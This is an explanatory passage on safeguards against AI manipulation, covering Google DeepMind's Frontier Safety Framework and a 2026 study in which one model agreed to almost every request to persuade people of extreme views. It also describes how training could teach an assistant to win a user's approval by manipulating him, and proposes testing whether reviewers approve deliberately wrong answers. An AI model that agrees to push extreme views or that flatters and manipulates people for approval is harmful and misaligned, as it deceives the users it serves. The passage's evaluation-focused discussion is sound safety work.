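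A formal threshold doesn't guarantee cautious behaviour. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would try to persuade people of extreme views when asked. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never agreed, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request. These results don't conflict with Google's threshold, which concerns how much a model could change people's minds, but they show that developers also need to measure whether a model will agree to try. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement of whether a model has crossed the threshold, with limited external accountability.

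Most of these measures are about people who might use AI to manipulate the public. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, next to weapons and cyber-attacks, and deals separately with models that have harmful aims of their own. OpenAI's limits on political campaigning wouldn't help Daniel either, because training can make the assistant better at winning his approval without anyone misusing it. With each new version of the model, a developer could test for that more directly by slipping answers it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' normal work and counting how many they approve.
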